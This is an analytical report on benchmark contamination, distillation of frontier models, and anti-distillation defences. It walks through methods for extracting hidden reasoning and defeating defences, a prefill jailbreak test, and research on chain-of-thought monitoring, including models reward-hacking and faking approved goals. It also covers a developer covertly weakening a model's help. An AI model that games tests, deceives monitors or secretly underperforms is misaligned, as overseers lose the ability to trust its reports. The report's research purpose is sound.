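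In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that it had selected with the help of software engineers in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so a model that chose any other name failed. The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks, not to the whole benchmark, but it amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. That would leave a model that had not seen the solutions little room to improve on the best score at the time, 80.9%.

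OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini could do so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a setting that it apparently remembered from the software's release notes. Benchmarks built from public code are hard to keep free of contamination because a model that has learned a popular program thoroughly may also have learned the answers.

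The audit is good evidence that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's claim that rising scores increasingly reflect this exposure, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to discredit the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better, especially open models. This suspicion is less convincing because OpenAI named its own model among the contaminated ones.

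### Private questions, markers and replacements

The obvious remedy is to keep the test problems private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, only 12 of the 338 problems are public. This keeps the questions and answers away from most copiers, but the companies whose models Epoch tests can still see the questions.

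When Epoch tests a model through an API, the prompt includes the full text of the problem. The provider therefore receives the question and everything the model writes, but not the reference answer or the score. An employee who found the question in the logs could have somebody solve it and add the solution to the training data. Contracts may forbid this, but an outsider would struggle to detect it. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one set of its ARC-AGI puzzles "semi-private" for a similar reason. It doesn't publish them, but it uses them to test commercial models over the internet.

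Testing through a company's website can expose even more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a trial in which several models did not yet have an API, so Epoch entered the private problems into the companies' web apps with web search on. A model that searches for help with a private problem may reveal part of it to other sites. Testers who use a rival developer's API also give that developer the questions. With an open-weight model, they can avoid exposing the questions by running the model on their own computers.

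OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings for benchmarks that do go online. A canary string is a unique marker that a benchmark's creators put in every test data file so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. It works only if developers look for it. Anybody can delete the string, and people who discuss a question on a forum will probably quote the question without it. Adding a marker to SWE-bench also can't remove the original bug fixes from the public projects where they first appeared.

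Replacing the questions regularly works better against accidental contamination. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared models' scores on AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 with their scores on a newly released test. Leading reasoning models, including o1, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored between 7% and 30% lower on the new test. The new test may have been harder, but the drop is also consistent with the models having learned from the old questions. New questions can soon end up in training data too, and a competition with 30 problems gives only a rough measurement because each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

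Epoch AI has also assembled a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems, with solutions verified in the Lean proof-checking language. The answers can't leak because nobody has them. Epoch acknowledges that the Lean versions of the problems may contain errors, in which case a model could prove a different statement from the one mathematicians care about. Anyone could also use the proof checker as a reward in reinforcement learning, though a student model would learn nothing from it until it solved a problem.

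### Mistakes in private tests

Epoch AI's estimates of the errors in FrontierMath show how long mistakes can go uncorrected in a private benchmark. Its second review of a random sample of problems found errors in about one in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. By the time Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, the figure had risen to 42%, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and another 12 removed.

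Public benchmarks contain many mistakes too. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then retracted the recommendation. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. If that is right, a model that passed 80.3% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests that an incomplete fix could pass, and a model might have guessed or remembered what others required.

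Making a benchmark public lets people other than its owner find its mistakes. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge. They work at Alibaba, which had no part in running the exam. They left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the questions were valid. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Alibaba sells models that compete on such tests, but it published the revised dataset with notes on the errors, so others can check its changes.

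OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but this became public only when the company announced that o3 had scored just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for other models. Fortune (2025) reported that one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on the online forum LessWrong that nobody had told the contributing mathematicians about the funding, and that Epoch apologised. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI later received 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions.

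None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the withheld problems. The online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* included a comment calling the arrangement an obvious conflict of interest and a suggestion that OpenAI put its promises about the data in writing. Secrecy made the conflict worse, because OpenAI's competitors couldn't study the problems and independent mathematicians couldn't check them.

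That leaves very few people who can find faults in a private test. The owner can, as Epoch eventually did, and so can the funder and any reviewers they admit. Contributors can recheck their own problems. OpenAI says AI models have made finding faults much easier, and Epoch's review supports that. But auditors who use a commercial model through its API may have to send the provider the reference answers along with the questions, which would give it the whole test.

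### Benchmarks compared with API access

Public benchmarks probably add little to the risk of extraction because they contain so few questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, whereas Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges with its models to DeepSeek in February and 151 million to Alibaba in September. Nathan Lambert describes even the DeepSeek figure as quite small in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Asking the model being copied the same benchmark questions again would add little.

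Copiers can also find questions elsewhere. NuminaMath contains 860,000 competition problems with solutions, according to a reference in *Test-Time Scaling with Reflective Generative Model* (2025). Closing every benchmark wouldn't affect it, because it is a training collection. Anthropic says that Moonshot and Xiaomi sent Claude their own customers' requests, which are closer to what those companies' users want than benchmark questions are. Benchmarks would matter more to a small team, since 1,000 well-chosen questions were enough for *s1*. They would also matter more in fields where realistic tasks with reliable tests are hard to build.

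A copier can't use a benchmark's questions to extract anything without access to a teacher model. A developer can still use the benchmark's scoring code to train a model on that model's own attempts, but this is ordinary reinforcement learning and takes nothing from a competitor. API access gives a copier the teacher's answers to any questions the copier can find or invent. Keeping some test questions private is worthwhile because it prevents contamination, but it would barely slow a company that already has thousands of accounts.

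## Which defences slow extraction, and how well do they work?

Developers can slow extraction by controlling who holds an account, by restricting what the API accepts and returns, or by altering the model's text so that a model trained on it learns less. By their own measurements, the first two methods have made hidden reasoning much harder to obtain since the summer of 2026. Altering the text has worked poorly in academic tests that gave the copier realistic resources. Developers have not shown how good a model a rival could still train on the outputs it can obtain.

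### Controls on accounts

Providers try to limit how many outputs a copier can collect. They check who is signing up, cap requests from each account, and look for accounts that share an operator. After the July campaign that it linked to Moonshot, OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and widened its monitoring of related networks, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

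A daily cap on each account's exchanges does little by itself. On its peak day, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts. If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, which would hinder a programmer using a coding agent, the operators would have needed about 30,000 accounts to send as many. That isn't many more than the 24,000 or so accounts that Anthropic attributed to three other firms in February.

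Banning accounts quickly is more promising. The amount that a campaign collects is roughly

exchanges = accounts × requests per hour × hours before a ban

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation starts. At the pace of Alibaba's peak day, an account would send about 36 requests an hour, or 72 in two hours. If each account were banned at that point, reaching Alibaba's three-month total of 151 million exchanges would take about 2.1 million accounts. The operators could send requests faster, but that would make them easier to spot. However, only Anthropic's quickest bans happen within two hours, and its typical ones may take much longer.

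A provider can ban accounts this quickly only if it spots the patterns that link them. OpenAI says it acts against the whole network once it confirms a violation. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week this year. These counts are a poor measure of how well the controls work, because they rise both when detection improves and when operators open more accounts.

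An operator banned by one company can move to another, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI also passes on "indicators of compromise", details that help another provider recognise the same operators. Sharing can't help if a provider doesn't take part or doesn't apply the same protections. OpenAI had this problem with its own models because some customers reach them through other companies' services. According to Tom's Hardware, its next step after the July campaign was to give those partner-hosted versions the same protections as its own products.

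Account controls also can't stop a rival from buying transcripts of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did. The customers in those conversations may have done nothing suspicious.

### Limits on what the API offers

Providers can also remove features that help a copier. Many have restricted access to log-probabilities, which protects a model's final layer but does little to stop someone copying its behaviour. Some have withdrawn prefill, which lets a customer write the opening words of the model's reply and so control text that the provider's defences would otherwise shape. Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic removed prefill starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it.

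The newest limits are meant to stop operators from replaying encoded reasoning in new conversations to recover the text, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. OpenAI's API now ties the reasoning of its GPT-6.2 models to the conversation that produced it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the API discards the reasoning that followed a message if somebody rewrites that message, and older models with weaker safeguards can't read GPT-6.2's reasoning. Anthropic has made similar changes. KultureGeek says API accounts opened since 31 August can't alter certain parts of the earlier context when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Only the organisation that made the original request can use Sonnet 5.5's reasoning.

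These measures close one route, but a customer can still try to prompt the model to reveal its reasoning, so OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse such requests. Both companies also use classifiers, separate models that look for signs of extraction. OpenAI's classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, including anything it sends to outside tools, where reasoning could also leak.

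Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this design in use against other kinds of misuse. A first model that takes little compute screens every exchange, and a slower, more accurate one examines only those the first flags. The first model can flag some harmless exchanges because it doesn't refuse anything itself. The version that targets distillation covers five of Anthropic's recent models, and KultureGeek notes that less advanced ones don't necessarily have it. A copier could use those instead, but would be learning from a weaker model.

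Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before the model replies, in order to make repeated attempts expensive. Innocent customers whose requests set off the filters may also have to pay.

Most customers still see a summary of the reasoning, and Javaheri and colleagues found that this can be nearly as useful to a copier as the full trace. They trained some copies of a student model, Llama-3.2-3B, on full traces from an open teacher model, and others on approximate reasoning rebuilt from summaries and final answers. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed similarly. The researchers also applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and concluded that these models' summaries don't protect their reasoning ability.

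The rebuilt reasoning can differ from what the teacher wrote, as long as it gives the student a workable approach to the problem. Reinforcement learning can then correct many of its faults. Summaries are therefore a weak defence wherever a program can check the student's answers.

The result may not carry over to longer and messier tasks. Javaheri's group used a small student model and mathematics problems, which are about the easiest case for reconstruction because each step follows from the last. In OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment, exact traces still gave students an advantage at the largest computing budget. Even so, a company can't assume that hiding its traces will stop a student model from learning what they would teach.

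### Marking or altering the text

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's outputs. One common kind uses a secret rule to divide the vocabulary in half at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would fall in that half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is nearly six standard deviations above the average, so anyone who knows the rule can be confident that the text is watermarked.

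Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, try to carry such evidence over into the student by rewriting the teacher's reasoning so that a model trained on it acquires a signature the teacher's owner can verify. This could have helped in the dispute over Kimi K3, where investigators had only similar wording as evidence. But the signature can reveal copying only after it has happened, and it wouldn't show whether the developer extracted the text directly or bought it from a reseller.

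Output perturbation is meant to make copied text less useful for training. Libon and colleagues describe three methods: retraining the teacher so that its normal outputs make poor training data, rewriting reasoning traces after the model produces them, and interfering with the choice of each token as the model writes. They also report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed a related method, in which Anthropic's API silently added definitions of nonexistent tools to some sessions. A student trained on those sessions would presumably learn to call tools that don't exist.

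*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) introduced the best-studied method of the third kind. The provider tries to favour tokens that are acceptable to a reader but would harm a student model trained on them. It can't test every token on the copier's model, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in.

The provider first chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates which small change to the proxy's parameters would make it worse at that task most quickly. Call this direction g, and the proxy's current parameters θ. For each token x that the teacher might write next, the provider compares how likely the slightly worsened proxy is to write it with how likely the original proxy is:

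Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

Here ε is a small number that sets the size of the change. If the worsened proxy likes a token more than the original does, Δ is positive, and training on that token would tend to push a student towards the worsened version. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λΔ(x))

where p_T is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the second term disappears and the teacher writes normally. Suppose that the temperature is 1 and the teacher is choosing among three tokens, with invented values of Δ:

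| Token | Δ | λ = 0 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 70% | 54% | 37% |
| B | +10 | 25% | 41% | 59% |
| C | 0 | 5% | 5% | 4% |

At a strength (λ) of 0.05, the teacher is still more likely to choose A. At 0.1 it is more likely to choose B, which it would normally choose only a quarter of the time. The customer loses nothing if B is just another way to phrase the step, but gets a worse answer if B begins a mistake. The provider can't raise λ very far without the teacher choosing many tokens that begin mistakes.

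Libon and colleagues measured this trade-off on school-level word problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. They focused on strengths of up to 0.107, where the teacher still answered at least 70% of the questions correctly. In that range, when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%. Raising the temperature to make the teacher's writing more random gave a much worse trade-off. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama, so the method can harm a student from a different model family. But few customers would pay for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy to this defence.

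### How the defence fares against better copiers

The original test assumed a simple copier that asks each question once, keeps every answer and trains on all of it. Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether a defence works without first specifying what the copier can do. They describe a copier by its query budget Q, its data budget D and its interface profile P, which covers what the copier can send, how the provider processes the reply, and what the copier receives. They set no limit on what the copier does on its own computers, because the provider can't control it.

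Earlier tests treated a copier's prompt budget and call budget as the same number, but the two allow different strategies. A copier with 5,000 prompts and 20,000 calls can ask again whenever an answer looks wrong, while one with 20,000 prompts and 5,000 calls has to choose the most useful prompts. If a defence works by making some answers bad, the first copier may be able to get around it by asking again and discarding the bad ones.

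Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the teacher, proxy and student from the original study, and weakened the defence without giving the copier any extra calls. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy well above the level in the original evaluation, at every defence strength that left the teacher useful. They also varied the number of calls and whether the copier could use prefill, and concluded that small changes of this kind were enough to reverse the verdict on the defence. They weren't looking for the strongest possible attack, so a determined copier might do better.

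*The Distillation Game* reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Its adaptive student gives more weight to the examples that seem most useful to learn from. On two sets of mathematics problems, such students recovered substantially more ability from defended teachers than the usual tests suggested. The paper also proposes a defence that needs less computation and combines the teacher with a proxy student during text generation. Against adaptive students, the more computationally demanding defences lost much of their apparent advantage over this one, which also did less damage to the teacher's reasoning.

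Studies that compare many defences can share the same weakness. According to Libon and colleagues, DistillGuard, a 2026 benchmark study, assumed a copier who asks each question once and doesn't filter the replies. DistillGuard acknowledges that stronger adversaries could make the defences less effective. Ranking defences under these conditions may show which works best against a careless copier, but not whether any would hinder a company like Alibaba.

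Javaheri and colleagues kept the simple copier but let it continue training. They applied antidistillation sampling to a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. They then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen student on the results:

| Loss of teacher accuracy | Student after distillation | Student after further reinforcement learning |
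|---|---|---|
| 10% | Worse than with normal traces | Almost the same as with normal traces |
| 30% | Worse than with normal traces | Almost the same as with normal traces |
| 86% | Worse than with normal traces | Still worse |

The defence still worked after reinforcement learning only when it had made the teacher almost useless, so the student was simply learning from a very bad model. The researchers doubt that a company would accept even the 10% loss.

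The choice of student makes this experiment less conclusive than it looks. The smallest Qwen model gained almost nothing from distillation once it had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the defence had little benefit to remove. A Llama student, which gained much more, would have been a harder test. Still, the students that learned from mildly altered traces ended up slightly ahead of one that had never had a teacher, so the defence didn't make the copied data harmful. Together with Libon's results, this is good reason to doubt that small changes to the text will protect a model that customers still want to use.

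### What the companies measured

The companies report much better results for their own defences, but they measured something else. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims a fall of 90% to 99% in the data distillers collect. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a narrower version of the claim, that the number of "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower, but its headline describes a fall in attacks. Distillers might be making as many attempts as before and getting less reasoning from each, or collecting ordinary answers instead, which this figure wouldn't count.

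The range is also wide. If exchanges fell by the same proportion, a campaign of 23 million exchanges, like the one Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, would keep 2.3 million after a 90% fall and 230,000 after a 99% fall. The *s1* study suggests that either amount would be plenty for one narrow skill, but the difference could matter a great deal to a rival that wants a broad range of skills.

Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises. If some operators have found a method that its classifiers miss, the count would fall and the defences would look more successful than they are. The company acknowledges part of this uncertainty. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has yet to see an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new system, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* says the company doesn't know how long the protections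 will hold. Anthropic also says it has given up revenue from trillions of paid tokens, so it presumably did shut out a lot of traffic.

OpenAI's figures come from deliberate attacks rather than from observed traffic. It had six attacker models try to extract reasoning and adapt their attempts to the system's responses:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
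|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Adaptive attacks are a tougher test than a fixed list of prompts, and they avoid counting only what the company notices. But a real copier would choose whichever route works best. If each figure is the chance that a single independent attempt succeeds, the easier route took about two attempts per success before the change and now takes about 111. This 60-fold improvement is large, but much smaller than the 270-fold fall in the first row. An average can also hide one attacker who does much better than the rest. If the six made equal numbers of attempts and five of them always failed, the sixth could succeed 5.4% of the time and the average would still be 0.9%.

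At 111 attempts per success, a copier would need about 111,000 attempts to collect 1,000 traces. A large network could send that many requests in a day, but about 110,000 of them would fail, and OpenAI might notice. Refusals and classifiers therefore make the copier easier to spot, which makes account controls more effective. OpenAI hasn't published a test of the combination.

The one piece of outside evidence comes from an unnamed researcher at a large Chinese technology company, whom the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr quoted, according to unwire.hk (2026). The researcher said that getting useful training data once took a single distillation attempt but may now take ten, and that the team then has to filter and clean the data. This fits the lower end of Anthropic's range, but the evidence is thin because it is one person's estimate and unwire.hk notes that the original article is no longer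 online.

All of these figures measure how hard it is to obtain the teacher's hidden reasoning, or usable data in general, but not how well a student performs afterwards. A company could reduce leaks of exact traces to zero and still supply a rival with summaries, answers, code and grades. Javaheri's results suggest that in mathematics these may be nearly all the rival needs. To find out whether the new defences prevent useful distillation, a company would have to train a student on everything a copier can still collect, put it through reinforcement learning, and compare it with a student that had no teacher.

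### How many innocent users a small error rate catches

Anthropic says its safety system has a false positive rate below 0.1%, where a false positive is legitimate use mistaken for extraction. What the figure means depends on whether Anthropic is counting requests or accounts, which The Straits Times doesn't specify. KultureGeek and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) both link the figure to the classifiers, and KultureGeek also links it to charges for blocked requests. The rate therefore most likely counts requests, though neither outlet quotes Anthropic defining it.

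Take a hypothetical provider with a million innocent customers, each of whom sends 50 requests a day, and an error rate of exactly 0.1%. If the rate counts accounts, the provider wrongly flags 1,000 customers. If it counts requests, the provider blocks 50,000 legitimate requests every day. The chance that a customer who sends n requests has at least one of them blocked is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

provided that the errors are independent. Over a 30-day month, this gives:

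| Legitimate requests in the month | Expected wrongful blocks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 30,000 | 30 | Nearly 100% |

The customers in this example each send 1,500 requests a month, so about 777,000 of the million would trigger the filter at least once. Most would lose one reply and perhaps a small charge, which is far less serious than losing an account.

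Real errors probably aren't independent. The filter is more likely to wrongly flag someone who studies how models reason than someone who wants a recipe, so fewer people would have requests blocked than if errors were independent, but some of them would be blocked repeatedly. An average error rate across all customers can hide a much higher rate among researchers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* complains that Anthropic's classifiers have a history of flagging too much. That complaint is about earlier systems and doesn't measure this one, but it is a good reason to measure error rates separately for different kinds of users.

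The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends on how much extraction is going on. Suppose the hypothetical provider also receives 500,000 extraction requests a day and catches 90% of them. It blocks 450,000 extraction requests and 50,000 legitimate ones, so one block in ten is a mistake. If the defences then drive most copiers away and only 10,000 extraction requests arrive each day, the provider catches 9,000 of them and still blocks 50,000 legitimate requests. About 85% of its blocks are then mistakes, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. A provider that keeps the same filter after a campaign ends will therefore mostly block its own customers. It may want to loosen the filter or have a person review blocked requests, though the copiers might come back.

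### Whether technical defences can be enough

OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks the solution to distillation is ultimately technical, as Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported in July. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), published on 2 September, argues that technical measures alone probably won't be enough. They might make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse, but RAND doubts this would remove the underlying reasons to do it. It suggests that governments might need broader policy tools.

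RAND wrote before Anthropic and OpenAI published their figures. Those figures give Brockman's view some support, since they suggest that engineering can raise the price of a hidden trace many times over in a few months. But a rival compares that price with the cost of getting the same ability another way, by hiring experts, buying more chips or spending months on research. If a trace that used to cost a few cents now costs a few dollars, a company short of chips may still find it cheap.

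The defences could still determine how much copying happens. If copying cost ten times as much, a small firm might give up, while a large one might carry on and get less for its money. In the 36Kr article, someone in the AI data business said the new restrictions might affect Chinese model development even more than limits on chips do. If that is right, the defences are having an effect, but large firms also have more reason to look for a way around them.

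## What do the defences cost outside researchers?

Providers have withdrawn data and settings that some studies of closed models depend on, so outsiders can no longer do those studies. Other studies are still possible, but their results are harder to trust. Hidden changes to a model's answers do the most damage, because researchers can report that a feature is missing but can't correct for interference they don't know about. Researchers' public complaints mostly describe their own experience, which doesn't show how common these problems are.

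### Log-probabilities and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. When it gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them should be right. Anyone deciding when to trust a model and when to check its work needs to know this. Researchers test it by sorting answers into groups according to the probability the model gave them, and then calculating

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

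where ECE is the expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% but gets only 75% of them right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 60%, and gets 60% of those right. The error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI found that the model was well calibrated after pre-training but less so after post-training. To test whether the same is true of a newer model, outside researchers need log-probabilities, which many providers have restricted.

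When a provider withholds log-probabilities, a researcher can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this works badly for small probabilities. In Google's example, the label "Negative" had a probability of about 0.4%, so there is a 67% chance that it would never appear in 100 attempts. Asking each of 500 benchmark questions 100 times also takes 50,000 requests, compared with 500 using log-probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities therefore pushes honest researchers towards the repetitive, high-volume traffic that providers treat as a sign of extraction.

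Losing access to log-probabilities matters less with reasoning models. Such a model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning trace before it writes the answer out, so the answer may have a probability close to 100% even if another attempt would have ended differently. Asking the same question repeatedly captures that variation better than log-probabilities would.

### Prefill and controlled experiments

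Prefill lets a researcher write the start of the model's reply and see how the model continues it. For example, a researcher can begin the reply to "What is 17 × 24?" with the false statement that 17 × 20 is 350, to test whether the model corrects what looks like its own mistake. Without prefill, the researcher has to put the false step in the question, which tests whether the model corrects someone else's mistake. Prefill also allows a simple safety test, in which the researcher starts the reply to a dangerous request with "Sure, here are the steps" and checks whether the model continues.

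Libon and colleagues used a similar technique to score their student models. After a student finished reasoning, they added the words "Final Answer" and let it write another 32 tokens. This helps separate students that can't solve a problem from those that just don't state the answer. They could do this because they ran the students themselves. Nobody can do it through Anthropic's API with recent Claude models, which don't accept prefill.

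Removing prefill also stops people from using it to get harmful replies, so the safety test matters less for customers of that API. But the test's result would still be useful if somebody stole the model's weights, because the thief could start the replies however they liked.

### Reasoning traces and safety research

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. This matters for safety because automated monitors could read models' traces and flag signs of misbehaviour, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

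The proposal relies on the fact that information within a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To process a result further after the last layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it back in. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the trace. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning but doesn't have to, so a harmless-looking trace is weaker evidence that the reasoning was harmless.

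Traces have already exposed problems that answers alone would have hidden. Korbak and colleagues report that when a model exploits a flaw in a test, its trace often contains phrases that reveal this, such as "Let's hack". Somebody who saw only the answers might count the cheating as success. Traces have also shown models pretending to have goals that people would approve of, and have helped developers notice when a model had memorised a benchmark or recognised that it was being tested.

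Several of the studies that Korbak and colleagues recommend need the original text:

- Researchers can measure how readable a trace is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade traces for legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A summary would distort both grades, because the model that writes it may turn a garbled trace into clear English and leave out steps.
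- Researchers can change one step of a trace, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model probably wasn't relying on what it wrote. This requires a way to write into the trace as well as read it.
- Researchers can give a model a chance to misbehave and count how often a monitor catches it. If the monitor sees only a summary, a miss may be the fault of the summary.

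The August 2026 comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude and GPT also relied on the original text. The newer safeguards on hidden reasoning presumably make that test harder to repeat with newer models.

Developers have a good safety reason to hide traces from the public. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show traces to users, who could then report problems, but made no recommendation. They feared that companies would be pressured to train visible traces to look safe, and that the traces would then stop revealing models' bad intentions. OpenAI gave much the same reason for hiding o1's reasoning. But the argument is weaker against letting a few outside researchers read traces in confidence, because that would create little public pressure.

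Korbak and colleagues also want developers to test how well their models' traces can be monitored and to publish the results, methods and limitations. Outsiders would learn much more from this than from a summary, but they would still have to trust the developer's measurements.

### Hidden changes to the model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with some AI research. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the restriction covered "frontier LLM development", such as pre-training pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. Users would not see when it applied. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods, which included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. When Anthropic suspected distillation, it instead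 openly passed the request to a weaker model. The hidden restriction was meant to stop rivals from using Fable to build competing models by any method.

This could mislead an experimenter. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and 100 of them trigger the restriction. The model normally solves 80% of tasks, but only 50% when weakened. It will solve 320 of the 400 unaffected tasks and 50 of the others, so the researcher would report its ability as 74% instead of 80%. If the affected tasks all concern distributed training, the researcher would also conclude that the model is bad at distributed training, when Anthropic had weakened it on those tasks.

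If the model openly refused the 100 tasks, the researcher would know that it had solved 320 of the other 400 and would have scored between 64% and 84% without the refusals. That range is wide, but the researcher could report it honestly and readers could see the reason for it.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That could be a large share of those organisations' work. If they accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, it would have weakened at least 3%. An evaluator who tests whether AI can do AI research might well have been among them. Toner told the Senate that the public needs better information on this subject, because AI that speeds up its own development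 could become dangerous quickly.

The restriction also made it harder to study deception. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that safety researchers try to detect models that quietly underperform. A researcher who found Fable underperforming wouldn't have known whether the model had learned to do it or Anthropic had made it do so. The essay's author asked friends in safety research whether their work would trigger the restriction. Almost none could tell, and they were very reluctant to use the model. These are only one person's friends, but their uncertainty followed directly from the policy.

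Secrecy was meant to hinder attackers. As the essay explains, a visible refusal shows them that an attempt has failed, so they can keep adjusting their prompts until one succeeds. But secrecy also prevents honest users from reporting the filter's mistakes, which the developer needs to know about to make it more accurate.

Anthropic apologised almost immediately for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). One commenter on the essay said that Fable had since switched them to a weaker model while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

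The restriction itself remains, and critics objected to that too. Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* replies that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep competitors from building frontier models with Fable, but it also calls the secrecy a serious mistake. The secrecy was a much bigger problem for measurement than the restriction.

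### Fabricated tools and the Claude Code tracker

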